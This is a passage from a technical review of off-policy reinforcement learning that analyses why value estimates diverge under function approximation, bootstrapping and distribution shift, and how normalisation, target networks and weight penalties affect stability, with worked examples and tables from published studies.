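But most deep reinforcement learning retrains the whole network, so the features change along with the value estimates. The new features might represent the next round's targets better, or they might make different states look more alike and strengthen the feedback between their estimates. The size of the errors above, which came from linear fits on frozen features, therefore cannot be assumed to hold for networks trained end to end.

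### A mixture that misleads even without divergence

Data proportions can also produce a stable but wrong answer, as *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) showed with a four-state problem. The learner in that problem estimates the values of the best possible policy, so its targets use the highest-valued next action instead of the action chosen by a fixed evaluation policy.

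Two of the four states end the episode. In state 1, action A gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode, except for a 1% chance of leading to state 2. Action B gives a reward of −10 and always leads to state 2. In state 2, A gives −35 and B gives 30, and both end the episode. Without discounting, the true values of A and B are 100.3 and 20 in state 1, and −35 and 30 in state 2, so the best policy takes A in state 1 and B in state 2.

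The two estimates for action A share a weight: w in state 1 and 1.25w in state 2. No w can fit both 100.3 and −35, so the class is not realizable, and the fit depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Santos and colleagues compared regression on the true values with regression on bootstrapped targets. Solving their equations for four mixtures gives:

| Share of A records from state 1 | Estimate for A in state 1 | Estimate for B in state 1, true targets | Estimate for B in state 1, bootstrapped | States with the right action, true targets | States with the right action, bootstrapped |
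|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.4 | 20 | 20 | Only 2 | Only 2 |
| 50% | 22.1 | 20 | 20 | Both | Both |
| 60% | 34.9 | 20 | 33.6 | Only 1 | Only 1 |
| 70% | 49.0 | 20 | 51.3 | Only 1 | Neither |

(The estimate for A is from the bootstrapped fit; with true targets it differs by at most 0.2.)

Both actions are right only when the share is between about 48% and 52%. At 70%, the shared weight raises the estimate for A in state 2 to 61.3, although its true value is −35. This error stays in state 2 with true targets, but with bootstrapping it also enters the target for B in state 1, which rises from 20 to 51.3 and overtakes A. The estimates converge for every mixture because an episode lasts at most two steps and almost no feedback reaches the shared weight.

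### Networks trained end to end

Santos and colleagues then trained whole networks on logged data from six small tasks: two grid mazes, a set of parallel paths, and the classic pendulum, mountain-car and cart-pole problems. They compared a deep Q-network with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the value estimates for actions that are rare in the data. The behaviour policies ranged from optimal through random to deliberately bad. In half of the comparison, they also ensured that the data included every state-action pair at least once.

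Varied data generally gave the best policies. With nearly optimal but narrow data, the deep Q-network often failed, and it improved substantially when the researchers added the missing state-action pairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the usual explanation for such failures in fitted Q-iteration, which is that taking the maximum over next actions favours unrecorded actions whose values the network happens to overestimate. CQL performed much better than the deep Q-network on narrow data and gained little from the extra pairs.

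In the first maze, the worst dataset produced clearly runaway estimates in the deep Q-network. The reward is at most 1 per step and γ is 0.9, so no true value exceeds 10, yet the Q-error was 245,000. The average error was 0.05 with uniform data and 0.14 with data that covered 87% of the state-action pairs and came from a policy that acted randomly 60% of the time. In the mountain-car task, the worst error was only 51, which is within the range of possible values.

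Both methods did worse when the behaviour policy was far from optimal, even if the data included every state-action pair. Santos and colleagues suggest that such data slow the spread of values from state to state, much as the lopsided dataset in the first section slowed FQE. They also warn that simply joining datasets can make the results worse.

In this study the policy changed during learning, so the errors combine the effects of shift and of choosing actions using flawed estimates. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, separated these effects. They ran a learner that alternates between estimating values and improving the policy on a standard HalfCheetah dataset, and saved 90 policies from different runs and stages. For each policy they trained a Q-network from scratch, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, on fresh data from a copy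 of the behaviour policy. This network had played no part in choosing the policy, so any error came from evaluation alone.

The shift was measured by the average KL divergence between the two policies, which is zero if they choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as the evaluation policy favours actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes. The error was measured by comparing the network's estimates for 1,000 recorded state-action pairs with the average return of three simulated runs from each pair.

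The squared error was correlated with the KL divergence, and both generally increased as the learned policy moved away from the behaviour policy. A strong penalty on that movement kept the error low. These results extend the link between shift and error to networks trained end to end, but they cover only one dataset, and the correlation alone does not establish the cause. Policies further from the behaviour policy also differ in their true values, which can affect the size of the errors. Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the errors to a smaller effective sample rather than to divergence of value learning.

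The original networks systematically overestimated the values of the policies they had helped to choose, but the independently trained networks did not show this bias. Reports of inflated values during policy learning are therefore weak evidence about evaluating a fixed policy, where this selection effect is absent.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also avoided off-policy evaluation by estimating only the behaviour policy's values and improving the policy once. This method scored 83.3 on a medium-quality Hopper dataset, compared with 54.2 for repeated evaluation and improvement. On random HalfCheetah data, it scored 6.9 and the repeated method scored 16.3. When they mixed random and medium-quality HalfCheetah data, the single improvement scored higher even with a small share of medium-quality data.

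The benefit of random data there does not necessarily contradict the results of Wang and colleagues, who measured how accurately a fixed, skilled policy is evaluated rather than how well a learned policy performs. Wide coverage can help a learner find better actions even if its value estimates are poor.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still reports the instability. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025), Liu, Zhao and colleagues needed candidate Q-functions to test methods for choosing among them. In preliminary trials, FQE often diverged on policies trained with CQL, and other researchers told the team they had seen the same. Liu, Zhao and colleagues therefore computed the candidates' values by simulating 128 runs from each point, without bootstrapping.

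Another experiment, on the Hopper task, mixed records from the evaluation policy with records from a very different policy in varying proportions. Most selection methods became less accurate as the evaluation policy's share fell towards zero. Because the candidate estimates were fixed in advance, the experiment measures how the shift in the data affects the choice between them, not whether FQE diverges.

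Yu, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, controlled the shift more directly by holding the task, the evaluation policy and the number of trajectories fixed while moving the behaviour policy in steps from the evaluation policy to a distant alternative. They ran the experiment on a grid maze, tumour treatment, vehicle dispatch and sepsis care. Their method uses a network trained beforehand on many simulated evaluation problems. At the largest shift, it was more accurate than FQE and the other existing estimators in all four domains.

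In a wider set of tests with varying amounts of data, FQE's average error on the dispatch task was 13.2, compared with 0.57 for importance weighting and 0.32 for the pretrained network. These problems have few states and a fixed number of steps, so FQE's errors cannot grow without limit. The high error is more likely due to missing state-action pairs, since each dataset has only 4 to 24 trajectories.

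Two other studies are about policy learning. *Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum Learning-Based Trajectory Valuation* (2025) reports better and faster learning from mostly random or poor data when training prioritizes the more relevant trajectories. This fits the finding that extra data can hurt. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still starts from the problem that extrapolation errors spread through bootstrapping.

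None of these studies repeats the 2021 mixtures with a current network architecture. Liu and colleagues' experience suggests that the problem probably had not disappeared by 2025, but it is unknown how large the errors would be with newer networks, especially those with normalisation layers. When the features are frozen, the architecture matters only through its effect on M.

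## Divergence in neural networks and the effect of normalisation

The matrix M describes FQE only while the features stay fixed, and training a network end to end changes them at every step. But over one small step the network behaves almost like a linear estimate, so a matrix computed from its current weights shows whether the errors are about to grow.

### How training at one input moves other estimates

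Let f(x) be the network's estimate for a state-action pair x. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the estimate changes with each weight. The neural tangent kernel of two pairs is the product of their gradients:

k(y, x) = ∇f(y) · ∇f(x)

If the target at x exceeds the estimate by δ, a TD step with learning rate η changes the weights by ηδ∇f(x). This changes the estimate at any other pair y by about ηδ k(y, x), where k(y, x) = ∇f(y)·∇f(x) is the kernel.

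For a linear estimate, the gradient is the feature vector, so the kernel never changes. In the two-state example with features 1 and 2, k(1, 1) is 1 and k(2, 1) is 2, so an update in state 1 moves the estimate for state 2 twice as far as the estimate for state 1. For a tabular estimate, the kernel of two different pairs is 0.

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) used the kernel to separate the parts of the deadly triad in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*. To first order, an averaged step changes the estimates by the learning rate times the product of three factors: the kernel (function approximation), the frequency of each state-action pair in the data (off-policy learning), and the gap between targets and estimates (bootstrapping). For a fixed kernel, they proved that a small enough step is a contraction if each pair's estimate is influenced much less by all other pairs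 combined than by the pair's own records. At γ = 0.99, the combined influence of the other pairs must stay below about 0.5% of the pair's own, which they call extremely restrictive.

They also traced divergence in deep networks to the feedback seen in the two-state example. When a network generalises strongly, it raises its estimates for state-action pairs missing from the logged data, which contain no records to correct those estimates.

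### A test for self-excitation

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, turned this feedback into a test. Let X be the list of recorded pairs and X* the list of next pairs, with actions from the policy under evaluation. The TD errors are the estimates minus their targets:

u = f(X) − r − γ f(X*)

Let G(X, X) be the table of kernel values between recorded pairs, and G(X*, X) the table of kernel values between next pairs and recorded pairs. A gradient step that reduces the squared errors, with the targets held fixed, changes f(X) by −ηG(X, X)u. The same step changes f(X*) by −ηG(X*, X)u, which moves the targets. Substituting both changes gives the new errors:

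u_new = (I + ηS)u, where S = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X)

The errors grow if S has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. Yue and colleagues call its largest eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure (SEEM).

With a single record, S is a number. For a record from state 1 in the two-state example at γ = 0.9, it is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. If the estimate starts at 1, the target is 1.8. A step with η = 0.1 raises the estimate to 1.08 and the target to 1.944, so the gap widens from 0.8 to 0.864. The next step is larger, and the gap widens again.

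A single record can excite itself in this way only if the gradient at the next pair is more than 1/γ times as long as the gradient at the recorded pair, because the dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths. If the two gradients are identical, S equals −(1 − γ) times the squared gradient length, which is negative.

For a linear estimate, the non-zero eigenvalues of S equal −n times those of LSTD's matrix A, where n is the number of records. In this case, averaged TD diverges at every learning rate if SEEM is positive. SEEM extends the stability condition for TD to networks. It doesn't cover FQE with complete regressions, whose stability depends on M.

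Yue and colleagues tested SEEM on D4RL, a standard collection of logged control data, with three-layer networks. When they varied the discount factor, the value estimates passed one million in the runs with a positive SEEM. Within individual runs, the estimates stayed stable until SEEM rose sharply. In one maze run, though, SEEM detected the rise in the estimates under only one scaling of the kernel and stayed low under the other.

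### How fast the estimates grow

With a linear estimate, S is constant and the errors grow exponentially. In a deeper network, the kernel grows along with the estimates. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so if the bias terms are negligible, multiplying every weight of an L-layer ReLU network by λ multiplies its output by about λᴸ and its kernel by about λ²ᴸ⁻². When Yue and colleagues multiplied the weights of a diverging three-layer network by 5, the output grew by a factor of 124.99 and the kernel by a factor of 624.99, against predictions of 125 and 625.

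Larger estimates therefore make each step more powerful. Under plain gradient descent, the size of the errors follows

‖u‖ ∝ 1/(1 − cηt)^(L/(2L−2))

where t is the number of steps and c is a constant that depends on SEEM. The denominator reaches zero after a finite number of steps. With two layers, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and 1/‖u‖ falls along a straight line.

That line let Yue and colleagues predict when a run would collapse. In their test task, the agent moved around a plane in steps of 0.01 and every reward was zero, so all true values were zero. They trained a two-layer network with 200 hidden units on 100 random state-action pairs at γ = 0.99. A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 was

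1/‖u‖ ≈ 0.87 − 0.00144t

which predicted a collapse at step 605. They continued the run, and its values overflowed at that step. According to the fitted line, ‖u‖ was only about 6.6 at step 500 and about 140 at step 600, so most of the growth came in the last few steps.

Most networks in practice are trained with the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, so a larger gradient no longer produces a larger step. Once the direction of growth settles, every weight moves by about η per step. The weights then grow linearly with t, and the estimates of an L-layer network grow like tᴸ. Yue and colleagues observed this cubic growth in three-layer networks on D4RL. Ten times as many steps make the estimate a thousand times larger, but each doubling takes longer than the last. A curve that flattens on a logarithmic scale is therefore not evidence that training will converge.

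These laws assume that the learning rate is very small and that, after some point in training, the kernel keeps its direction, meaning that all its entries grow in proportion. Yue and colleagues observed such a point in all their D4RL tasks but could not explain it. Because they studied policies that choose the highest-valued action, they also had to assume that these actions converge, an assumption that a fixed evaluation policy meets automatically. Their analysis and the experiments that test it leave out slow-moving target networks. New data arriving during training would disturb the kernel's direction.

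### Why many deep Q-networks recover

Earlier experiments were more reassuring. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, trained deep Q-networks on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three runs of each setting. No run produced unbounded values. However, with rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, true values cannot exceed 100 in magnitude, and many estimates did. They call this soft divergence. Estimates often passed a million and then fell back below 100.

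Standard Q-learning, with no separate target network, exceeded the limit in 61% of runs. The rate depended on all three parts of the triad:

| Change to standard Q-learning | Lower rate of soft divergence | Higher rate of soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rewards before bootstrapping | 21% with ten steps | 94% with one step |
| Network size | 53% with small networks | 67% with larger networks |
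| Choice of records | 52% with uniform sampling | 77% with strong priority for large errors |

The last row is the closest to a test of distribution shift, because prioritising records with large errors changes how often each state appears in training. Double Q-learning, which uses a target network and reduces overestimation, was much more stable, but its rate also rose, from 2% to 23%.

Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced the recovery in the two-state example by replacing the estimate wφ with w(φ + c), where c is a second adjustable weight that starts at 0. With equal numbers of records from both states, the estimates first grew and then converged to zero. This is probably because the new weight adds w² to every kernel entry, so once w is large, a step in either state moves both estimates by almost the same amount. Discounting then keeps the target from rising faster than the estimate.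 At γ = 0.9 and c = 0, SEEM turns negative once w exceeds about 1.4. The kernel's direction changes as the estimates grow, whereas the growth laws assume that it stays fixed.

Networks recovered less in later experiments that trained them harder on the same data. The Atari agents made one update for every four actions and kept collecting new records. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 random samples and made up to 100,000 updates before collecting more, which resembles training on a fixed log. The estimates grew drastically, even for recorded state-action pairs. Learning could resume afterwards, but often only after a long time. In a humanoid task with 32 updates per action, the estimates also diverged at arbitrary points during ordinary training.

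Hussing and colleagues suspect that overestimated values for unrecorded actions start the growth and that Adam's momentum then amplifies it. When they kept the policy close to the recorded actions, the growth was much smaller but did not disappear.

Network size also affects divergence. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained agents on simulated robots and stopped a run when its loss or value estimates exploded. With layers of 2,048 units and four updates per action, they stopped 31 of 64 Walker2d runs within 80,000 steps. At 16 updates per action, they stopped all ten runs with these large networks, but none of 24 runs with layers of 256 units and smaller batches.

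Growth during the first 15,000 steps helped predict how soon a run would fail, correctly ordering about 78% of comparable pairs of runs on Walker2d and 98% on Ant. However, extrapolating the early exponential trend predicted failure on Walker2d a median of 32,000 steps too soon. Growth slowed on a logarithmic scale in all 72 failed runs that Bu and colleagues checked for curvature, as expected from the polynomial law for Adam.

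### Why layer normalisation limits distant influence

Far from the data, a ReLU network becomes a linear function of its input, because each unit stays either on or off as the input moves further out. Its gradient with respect to the weights grows with distance. In the smallest case, f(x) = a·max(0, wx) with a = w = 1, the gradient for positive x is (x, x), so k(x, x) is 2x² and k(4x, x) is 8x². A step at x therefore moves the estimate at 4x four times as far as the estimate at x, which is worse than in the two-state example.

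Yue and colleagues mapped this effect in a two-layer network with two inputs. A small change in the estimate at (0.1, 0.2) changed the estimate at (4, 4) by about 4.5 times as much. In their policy-learning runs, the chosen actions also moved to the edge of the permitted range as the estimates diverged, so the targets were computed at the inputs whose estimates training affected most.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values for each input and divides the result by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the values by ten doesn't change the result. Yue and colleagues proved that in a two-layer network without layer normalisation, the kernel between a fixed pair and a pair at distance λ grows in proportion to λ along some directions, whereas layer normalisation keeps it below a constant. In their map of the normalised network, a training step had the most influence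 at the training point, and its influence declined with distance.

A bounded kernel does not guarantee a negative SEEM, because equal gradient lengths prevent self-excitation by one record but not by several together. Yue and colleagues describe their argument as an intuitive explanation rather than a rigorous proof. Suppose that, in the construction with ordinary and special states, the four ordinary states are the recorded ones and all lead to the special state. A step at one ordinary state moves the special state's estimate only half as far as that state's own, so no record can excite itself. But equal steps at all four move the special state's estimate twice as far as each of their own, so SEEM is 2γ − 1, or 0.8 at γ = 0.9, as in the two-state example.

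### Other forms of regularisation

Yue and colleagues compared layer normalisation with four common alternatives. They measured SEEM on a Walker2d dataset, using the learning algorithm TD3 without a slow-moving target network. They also measured how well the resulting policies performed in two large mazes, starting from a different algorithm:

| Method | What it does | SEEM and estimates on Walker2d | Score in maze 1 | Score in maze 2 |
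|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Estimates diverged | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Layer normalisation | Rescales each layer's values for every input | Low SEEM, stable estimates | 72.7 | 66.5 |
| Weight normalisation | Separates the length of a weight vector from its direction | Lower SEEM, milder divergence | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| Batch normalisation | Rescales each unit using its mean and variance over a batch | SEEM low at first, then rising; estimates oscillated | 1.0 | 2.1 |
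| Dropout | Switches off random units during training | Similar to no regularisation | – | – |
| Weight decay | Shrinks all weights slightly at each step | Similar to no regularisation | – | – |

The placement of normalisation mattered in the first maze, where networks scored 72.7 with all three hidden layers normalised and at most 17.8 with only some of them normalised. In the second maze, networks scored at least 60 with every placement. Hussing and colleagues found dropout and weight decay somewhat more helpful in their experiment, but neither was sufficient to prevent divergence. In the same experiment, scaling the final feature vector to length 1 fully prevented it.

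In a harder test, Yue and colleagues kept only a random 10% or 1% of the transitions in nine robot datasets. In a complete trajectory, the next state of one transition is the starting state of another, so training also corrects the value estimate used in the target. In a 1% sample, the following transition is almost always missing. With so little data, values diverged in all the existing algorithms they tested, including those with built-in safeguards.

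Layer normalisation improved all of them on both sample sizes. With 1% of the data, the total score over the nine tasks rose from 50 to 300 for CQL and from 70 to 228 for TD3+BC, which trains the policy partly to imitate the data. A total of 300 is only 33 per task, whereas the best methods average more than 90 on the full datasets. With all the data, normalisation made little difference.

Normalisation can make training more stable but also lower the return. Bu and colleagues trained 32 pairs of Walker2d agents with and without layer normalisation. They had to stop 17 of the unnormalised runs and none of the normalised ones. In the 15 pairs where neither run was stopped, however, the median return was 84.8 with normalisation and 251.7 without.

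The poor results for batch normalisation may depend on how researchers applied it. Yue and colleagues suggest that their value and target networks shared batch statistics even though the actions fed to the two networks came from different distributions. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that using statistics from the current batch instead of stored ones reversed the damage in C51, a variant of the deep Q-network. When the statistics were chosen suitably, batch normalisation also matched layer normalisation over the course of training on 26 Atari games and had a higher final score.

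### A convergence guarantee for wide networks

In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024), Gallici, Fellows and colleagues proved that layer normalisation and a penalty on large weights can together make TD converge on off-policy data. They split the possible instability into a part caused by the data and a part caused by the curvature of the network. The curvature part shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the width of the normalised layer.

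For the part caused by the data, choose any direction v in the space of weights. Let p be the rate at which the estimate at the recorded pair changes along v, and q the rate for the next pair. TD is stable if the average of γpq − p² is negative for every v. On-policy data ensure this because p and q then have the same mean square. Off-policy, q can be much larger, but completing the square gives a limit:

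γpq − p² ≤ γ²q²/4

Layer normalisation keeps the final features at a length of at most 1. If the last activation function has a slope of at most 1, then q² for the final-layer weights is at most the squared length of v, so the instability is at most γ²/4 times that squared length, whatever the data. A penalty on the final layer slightly stronger than this bound offsets the instability. The theorem requires a sufficiently wide network, smooth activation functions, bounded weights and decreasing learning rates.

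TD can converge to an inaccurate estimate, as Gallici and colleagues point out. In the example with four recorded states at γ = 0.9, the instability is 0.200 and the limit is 0.2025, so the penalty is necessary. With a penalty of twice the limit, TD converges, but to −0.98 times the true values. LSTD would find the true values from the same data and features without the penalty.

Gallici and colleagues recommend using the penalty sparingly. In Baird's counterexample, layer normalisation provided most of the stability and a small penalty provided the rest. Normalisation alone was enough in all their other tasks.

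The parallelised Q-network (PQN) algorithm uses neither a target network nor a large store of old records. It reached human-level scores in 40 of 57 Atari games. But PQN collects fresh data from many copies of the game at once, using a policy close to the one it is learning, so the distribution shift is much milder than with historical logs. Its success shows that normalised networks can learn without target networks, but provides little evidence about whether they can do so under severe shift.

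### When the evaluation policy is fixed

Most of these experiments changed the policy during training and judged it by the rewards it earned. The workshop paper *Importance of Representation Learning for Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation* (2021) studied deep FQE, where the evaluated policy stays fixed, and found that simple feed-forward networks diverged. Three changes reduced the problem: residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input; a representation shared between several evaluation policies; and hypermodels, which generate the weights of another network. Divergence can therefore occur even when the policy doesn't change during training, and it depends on the architecture as well as the data.

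Normalisation limits how errors spread, but it cannot supply the outcomes of actions missing from the data. In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) studied a task where a simulated dog learns to walk. They returned the simulator to recorded states and tried the current policy's actions there. The Q-network's error was larger on these new transitions than on held-out records, even though its architecture included protection against divergence.

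Their analysis of linear TD explains why these actions matter. The matrix that determines stability is the sum of two parts. The first describes each behaviour policy evaluated on its own data, where TD is stable. The second is proportional to the difference in action probabilities between the behaviour policies and the evaluation policy, and can remove that stability.

MAD-TD addresses the second part by learning a model of the environment. In each training batch, it replaces 5% of the records with simulated ones that start from a recorded state but use the current policy's action. With these simulated records, performance on the dog tasks improved or held steady as the number of updates per action rose, whereas without them it stagnated or fell. Simulated records with random actions gave almost no benefit, so the choice of action mattered more than the extra data.

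The same method could be used with a fixed evaluation policy, but 5% may not be enough. If all records in the two-state example come from state 1, replacing 5% of them with accurate simulations from state 2 lowers the growth factor only from 1.80 to 1.64 at γ = 0.9. The model must also predict the outcome of actions that the data may lack, such as insulin doses that clinicians rarely gave to similar patients.

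Many methods for learning from logged data avoid divergence by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour, but the strength of this constraint is hard to set. In one of the large mazes, Yue and colleagues found that a weak constraint let the values diverge after a promising start, while a strong one kept the agent from leaving the maze. With layer normalisation, the weak constraint was enough to prevent divergence.

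Other methods, including CQL and TD3, use deliberately pessimistic value estimates. TD3 takes the smaller of two networks' estimates. The learned policy then tends to avoid actions whose values are uncertain, which reduces the distribution shift.

Neither approach gives the value of a fixed evaluation policy. If a hospital wants to know the value of a particular dosing rule, moving the rule closer to the clinicians' choices gives the value of a different rule. Pessimistic targets leave the rule unchanged but underestimate its value by design, and they cannot reduce the distribution shift because the estimates no longer affect the rule.

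## Changing the update: target networks, penalties and gradient corrections

When the evaluation policy is fixed, a remedy has to change the data, the features or the update rule, and the update rule is the easiest to change. Researchers have changed it by computing the targets from older weights, penalising large weights, or replacing the TD step with a gradient step on a fixed error function.

### Target networks

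A target network holds a copy of the weights, θ̄, fixed for t steps between refreshes. With linear estimates, this is the partially fitted FQE described earlier, and each step, averaged over the data, is

θ ← θ + α (b + γΣcr θ̄ − Σcov θ)

The steps move θ towards the next FQE fit, and the matrix R = (I − αΣcov)ᵗ gives the part of the gap that remains after t steps. An error v in the old copy therefore becomes

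[R + (I − R)M] v

in the new one. If α is small enough, R shrinks to zero as t grows, which leaves M, the iteration matrix of FQE.

A target network computes the update targets from a copy of the weights that is refreshed every t steps. With one weight and a small learning rate, the t steps between refreshes multiply the weight by a weighted average of 1 and M, where M is the factor that would result from fitting the weight fully to the copy's targets. If M is above 1, the weight grows for every value of t. In the two-state example with features 1 and 2, γ = 0.9 and all records from state 1, M is 1.8. At a learning rate of 0.1, refreshing the copy every 100 steps instead of every step lowers the average growth factor from 1.08 to 1.006 per step, but the weight still grows 1.8-fold between refreshes.

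A target network can cause divergence when M is below −1. For example, if the feature in state 2 is −2, M is −1.8 and TD converges without a target network. With four steps per target, each refresh removes 96% of the error. With 12 or more steps, each refresh overshoots the correct weight by more than the previous error, so the weight diverges.

Baird's example is the opposite case, because FQE converges and TD does not. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, ran Baird's example with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.01. The weights diverged when each target was held fixed for 1, 5 or 10 steps, and converged when it was held for 500 or more. For averaged updates on the textbook version of the example, the formula above gives a threshold of about 77 steps.

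| Example | Learning rate | Decisive eigenvalue of M | Steps per target that give convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features 1 and 2, 20% of records from state 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | Any number |
| Features 1 and 2, all records from state 1 | 0.1 | 1.80 | None |
| Features 1 and −2, all records from state 1 | 0.1 | −1.80 | 1 to 11 |
| Baird's example | 0.01 | 0.99 | About 77 or more |

Holding the target network fixed for longer therefore helps if FQE meets the spectral-radius condition of Perdomo and colleagues, but eventually hurts if an eigenvalue of M exceeds 1 in magnitude. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that target networks change how the weights evolve but not their fixed point, which remains the LSTD solution.

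Many deep-learning programs refresh the copy gradually, moving it a small fraction β of the way towards the current weights at each step. If the current weights stay close to the regression's solution, this replaces each eigenvalue λ of M with 1 − β(1 − λ). When the real part of λ is below 1, a small enough β gives the new eigenvalue a magnitude below 1. Gradual refreshing with β below 0.71 therefore stops the overshoot at λ = −1.8, but no β stops the growth at λ = 1.8.

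### How many steps, and under which conditions

Fellows and colleagues proved that a finite number of steps between target updates is enough if FQE is stable and the learning rate is small but does not shrink to zero. Their result also covers nonlinear estimates if the weights stay in a region where these conditions hold. The number of steps needed depends on the learning rate times the smallest curvature of the regression loss, which for a linear estimate is the smallest eigenvalue of Σcov. Suppose a round of FQE leaves at most 85% of the error and a TD step enlarges it by at most 50%. The bound then requires 28 steps if that product is 0.1, and 275 if it is 0.01. If the learning rate decays to zero, any fixed number of steps eventually acts like one slightly larger TD step, so the target network no longer adds stability.

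In *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (2024), Che, Xiao and colleagues made FQE stable by using more features than there are distinct state-action pairs in the data. The estimate can then match every target exactly, but instability can still arise when it extrapolates from recorded pairs to next pairs missing from the data. One version of their condition requires each next pair's value to be a linear combination of recorded values, with coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most 1, so that no bootstrapped value exceeds the largest recorded estimate in absolute value.

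Data that contain every state-action pair meet this condition. Complete episodes also meet it if the update reuses and reweights the recorded next actions. In the construction with four ordinary states and one special state, the special state's value is half the sum of four others. The coefficients therefore add up to 2, which violates the condition, so a target network cannot help.

Neither overparameterization nor a target network is enough alone to prevent divergence. Plain TD diverges on Baird's example even though the example has eight weights for seven states. The two-state example diverges even with a target network because it has only one weight. For Baird's example at γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.01, the formula of Che and colleagues guarantees convergence only with about 2,200 steps per target, far more than the actual threshold of 77.

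Wu and colleagues warn that more steps per target can cause divergence when the features are linearly dependent, unless the learning rate is reduced. In a redundant direction, Σcov has an eigenvalue of zero, and the preconditioner grows in proportion to t. But this growth cannot change the weights by itself, because every update is a sum of recorded feature vectors, which have no component in that direction.

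Redundant features harm convergence by making a given learning rate too large for the regression. If all records come from state 2 and γ is 0.9, TD at a learning rate of 1 multiplies the weight by 0.6 per step. If the target is instead refreshed every two steps, the weight grows by a factor of 1.8 per refresh, because the inner regression is stable only at learning rates below 0.5. Duplicating the feature halves that limit to 0.25. The positive results exclude this problem because they assume a learning rate at which the regression converges.

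Sampling noise limits what longer holding periods can achieve, even in stable problems. *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (van der Werf, Rozada and Marques, 2026) analyses TD with independent samples from the evaluation policy's long-run distribution. Its bound on the error shrinks geometrically to a floor that depends on the learning rate and the noise, but not on the number of steps per target, t. Increasing t therefore reduces the number of refreshes needed, but not the final error. The bound applies for every t if the regression's sensitivity to its targets is below a certain limit, and for no t otherwise. It gives no guarantee for the example with the feature −2, although up to 11 steps per target work there.

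### Penalties on the weights

A ridge penalty adds η‖θ‖² to the regression loss, where η sets its strength. Each FQE round then gives

θₖ₊₁ = (Σcov + ηI)⁻¹ (b + γΣcr θₖ)

so the iteration matrix becomes γ(Σcov + ηI)⁻¹Σcr. A large enough η brings its spectral radius below 1 for any data. In TD, the penalty subtracts αηθ at each step. If either method converges, it reaches the solution of (A + ηI)θ = b, which LSTD with the same penalty computes directly.

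In the two-state example, the growth factor falls to

γ(4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p + η)

and FQE converges once η exceeds −A. If all records come from state 1 and γ is 0.9, A is −0.8, so η must exceed 0.8. But the penalty also multiplies the solution by A/(A + η). With the rewards −0.8 and 0.2, for which the correct weight is 1, the results are:

| Penalty η | FQE growth factor | Solution of the penalised system |
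|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.29 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.06 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | −8 |
| 1.6 | 0.69 | −1 |
| 8 | 0.20 | −0.11 |

Every penalty that makes FQE converge also gives the weight the wrong sign, so an estimate of zero for both states would be more accurate. This problem does not appear in the classic counterexamples because all their rewards are zero, so the correct weights are also zero and the penalty pulls the estimate towards them.

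Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, combined a ridge penalty with a gradually updated target network. The target network changes ever more slowly relative to the current weights, so each regression is nearly complete before its targets change. They proved that linear off-policy evaluation then converges to the penalised LSTD solution if the features are small enough relative to √η. The method also limits the length of the weight vectors, but the limits can be so large that they rarely take effect.

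For the two states with equal numbers of records and γ = 0.9, their condition requires η to exceed about 2.0, but FQE converges whenever η is above 0.2. At η = 2.0, the estimate is −0.11 times the true value. They also give a sufficient condition for TD with a penalty and no target network, which here requires η above 3.4.

Zhang and colleagues found that on Baird's example, TD with a target network converged even without a penalty, whereas TD with a mild penalty and no target network diverged. They also tested a two-state problem by Kolter in which the features can almost represent the true values. Without a penalty, the error of the LSTD solution became arbitrarily large when about 71% of the data came from one state. This spike remained with a penalty weight of η = 0.01 but disappeared at 0.02 and 0.03.

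### A penalty that makes a good estimate worse

The success in Kolter's problem does not generalise. Manek and Kolter (2022) constructed a three-state problem in *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning*, with true values of 1, 2.2 and 1.05 at γ = 0.99. From any state, the next state is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Two features represent the true values to within 0.0001. States 1 and 2 each supply 5% of the data, and state 3 supplies the other 90%.

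For this mixture, A has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so TD diverges without a penalty. LSTD gives nearly exact values. Adding η shifts both eigenvalues upwards, and the negative one passes through zero at η ≈ 0.0634. Solving the penalised system at several strengths gives:

| Penalty η | State 1 (true value 1) | State 2 (true value 2.2) | State 3 (true value 1.05) | Length of the error vector |
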